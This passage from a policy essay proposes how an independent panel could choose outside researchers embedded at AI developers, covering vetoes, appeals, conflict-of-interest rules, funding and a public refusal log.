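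In the third row, the panel replaces each vetoed project from the same pool, and the host vetoes a third of the inconvenient replacements too. The inconvenient share of the panel's picks falls from 30 to 22.2 per cent, which removes over 60 per cent of the gain. The host would need only about two vetoes in every three cohorts. It could give a plausible reason for each, and outsiders would need years of records to notice a pattern.

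A host could also cancel the gain without vetoing anything. It might decide, in good faith, that inconvenient questions are now the panel's job and stop choosing them for its own six places. The overall share of inconvenient questions would then be 15 per cent, lower than before the panel existed. If they made up about 5 per cent of the host's own picks, the overall share would be the same as before. The programme should therefore publish the share separately for the host's picks and the panel's picks.

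### Who appoints and pays the panel

A nonprofit would run the selection. Its board would need the approval of both the host and a body with different interests, such as a regulator or, where there is none, a group of insurers and large customers. The board would then appoint nine panel members without asking either side, much as the Health Effects Institute's board appoints its committees.

The panel would write the call for proposals, although the host could suggest topics. The panel would also decide which proposals are sound. If the host's staff screened proposals before the panel saw them, they could remove inconvenient ones, perhaps because they sincerely thought them impractical. The host would instead comment in writing on each project's feasibility, and the applicant could reply.

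At Anthropic's 2026 rates, 12 fellows cost about $1.5 million for four months, not counting mentors' time. If three reviewers each spent two hours on each of 100 proposals at $150 an hour, selection would cost $90,000, only 6 per cent of that sum.

The host can reasonably pay for the places, since it benefits from the research, but it should not be able to withdraw the panel's money if it dislikes a choice. Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long term and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work yet. Until there is, each host could pay several years' contributions in advance.

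The panel could borrow two conflict-of-interest policies that Bak-Coleman recommends as models. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to companies with competing products, and they let a panel member with a relevant tie discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

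A panel member who in the past four years had worked for, taken money from or discussed a job with the host or one of its competitors could explain a proposal's technical merits but not vote on it. Letting such people speak is important because former employees often know best whether a project would work. Anthropic's rule against its evaluators holding equity could also apply to panel members and their close relatives.

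### The veto and the appeal

The host needs a veto because the panel might admit someone who secretly works for a foreign government, or approve a project that would copy customers' messages to a university server. The veto would cover only security and confidentiality, much like the limited grounds on which a platform can object under Article 40. The host would have ten working days to explain its reasons in writing, in enough detail for an expert to check them.

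Some companies have reserved similar judgments for themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* quotes terms in which Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a security researcher was acting in good faith. These terms spare a company from arguing with real criminals, but they leave an honest researcher with nowhere to take a complaint.

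Under this design she could appeal to three outside security specialists. The nonprofit's board would appoint them, and the host would clear them to read secret material. They would have ten working days to uphold the veto, overturn it or order a safer version of the project, and the panel would keep the place open in the meantime. In Transluce's pilot, by contrast, the last appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

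If half of the vetoes failed on appeal, the inconvenient share would recover from 19.9 to 22 per cent. If the panel instead had to replace each vetoed project with another on an equally inconvenient question, the share would stay at 23.8 per cent for as long as it had such proposals left. The host could still veto dangerous projects but would gain little by inventing a security problem.

The computer science teacher's project shows how the appeal might work. The panel selects her monitoring test, and the host vetoes it because she would stage harmful actions in live traffic and read logs that contain customers' messages. Both reasons are good, so the specialists tell her to use a sealed copy of the system and logs from the company's internal agents. She can still find out how often the monitor misses harmful actions by those agents, but not how well it works on customers' agents.

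### Access and the refusal log

A place is of little use to a researcher who can't get the logs. If the host's own picks all got the access they needed but half of the panel's inconvenient projects never did, only 16.3 per cent of the 12 projects would be both inconvenient and workable, a smaller share than if the host had filled every place.

Applicants would therefore list the records, models and people they need, and the host would sign a schedule of access before the term began. OpenAI has already written a similar list for the first stage of Apollo Research's pilot. It promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and researchers who can explain them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reprints the list.

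If the records arrived six weeks late, the host would have to extend the term by the same amount. The extra stipend, about $23,000 at Anthropic's 2026 rate, would be too little to make a large developer hurry. But the researcher would still get her full four months of research if she could stay on, which someone with teaching duties might not be able to do.

Transluce plans to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and declined. A refusal log for the whole programme would also cover vetoes of people and projects. Each entry would describe the subject in one sentence and give the access requested, the reason for the refusal and the result of any appeal. It would leave out the researcher's name unless she agreed to be named, because future employers may read the log. If the subject itself was secret, the entry would be shortened, and the security specialists would confirm that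 it was accurate.

The log would also record how many inconvenient proposals the host and the panel received and accepted. Two reviewers would classify every proposal as inconvenient or not before anyone made a choice, so that a host couldn't later relabel a mild project as inconvenient.

### Leaks and reluctant mentors

Visiting researchers can leak as much when their host chooses them as when a panel does, so developers' fear that outsiders will leak trade secrets applies equally to both methods. Researchers chosen by the panel would go through the same background checks and use the same company devices as those chosen by the host. Panel members would need to know few secrets, since they would judge proposals written by outsiders.

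These precautions deal with most of the problem, but the host would still know less about a stranger than about someone its staff had interviewed for hours, and nothing can stop a researcher from remembering what she has read.

Mentoring is a harder problem, because a researcher whose project nobody at the company wanted may wait days for answers and be told only what she asks about. The programme could split the mentor's job between an employee, who would arrange access and explain the systems, and an outside academic, who would advise on the research. If the employee's part took three hours a week on each project, six projects would take about 290 hours over four months, or a little over seven weeks of one person's time, which even a busy safety team could spare.

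The programme can't make employees volunteer useful information. Academics working with Meta missed network data they could have used because they hadn't asked the right question, even though their partners at the company were willing to help. Written guides to the company's data would help a little. Fellows who hope for a job would still have a reason to choose a project less critical of the company, whoever had admitted them.

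### Biased panels and scarce experts

Panel members have preferences too. If most of them worried about catastrophes from future AI, they might keep ranking studies of copyright or lost jobs too low to win a place. Members who disliked the host might prefer an embarrassing project to a useful one. A lottery would correct both problems if the panel held every proposal to the same standard of soundness. The log would help to show whether it did, because inconvenient projects should make up about the same share of the projects the panel accepts as of the proposals it receives.

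Ties to developers are harder to remove. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent because it has links to Anthropic employees and investors. METR replies that no AI company or executive funds it. Critics could make the same complaint about almost any group of experienced safety researchers, because the field is small and people move between its organisations. Disclosure and voting rules can deal with money and job offers, but they would not remove friendships or a shared outlook.

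Strict rules also leave fewer experts able to vote. If each expert had a 30 per cent chance of a recent tie to a given host, a panel of seven would have fewer than four voting members about 13 per cent of the time, and a panel of nine about 2.5 per cent of the time. The panel could also recruit statisticians, computer security specialists and medical researchers, since many weaknesses in a study's design have nothing to do with AI.

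Several hosts could share a panel to save experts' time. But a researcher it rejected would have nowhere else to apply, whereas MATS applicants can try another stream. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to AFP. Two panels with different members would be a reasonable compromise if enough people were willing to serve.

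The shortage would still affect the projects, because the people best qualified to serve on a panel are often the ones who would do the best research inside a developer, and they can't do both in the same round.

### Hosts that would rather close the programme

A host that dislikes these rules can stop hosting people, and nothing in the design can prevent it. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed out that companies could likewise leave that exercise silently at any time. A host could promise one cohort's notice and a public explanation. Contributions paid in advance would cover the stipends of researchers already admitted, but those researchers would still lose their access.

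Hosts have some reasons to accept a panel. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can supplement a developer's expertise and make its methods more independent. A panel could find good researchers the host's staff had never heard of. A favourable result would also be more convincing if the host hadn't chosen the person who produced it.

Whether critics should insist on a panel depends on how likely the host is to close the programme in response. A programme that the host fills alone produces an average of 2.1 inconvenient projects per cohort, compared with 2.9 if a panel fills half the places and the host vetoes nothing. If insisting on a panel created more than about a 26 per cent chance of closure, it would reduce the average number of inconvenient projects. If the host vetoed a third of the panel's inconvenient picks, even an 11 per cent chance of closure would cancel nearly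 all the benefit.

A cautious host could start by letting the panel fill fewer places. If the panel filled only two of the 12, and the host could demand a safer version of a project but not reject it, the inconvenient share would be 19.7 per cent. That is almost the same as if the panel filled six places and the host vetoed a third of the panel's inconvenient picks.
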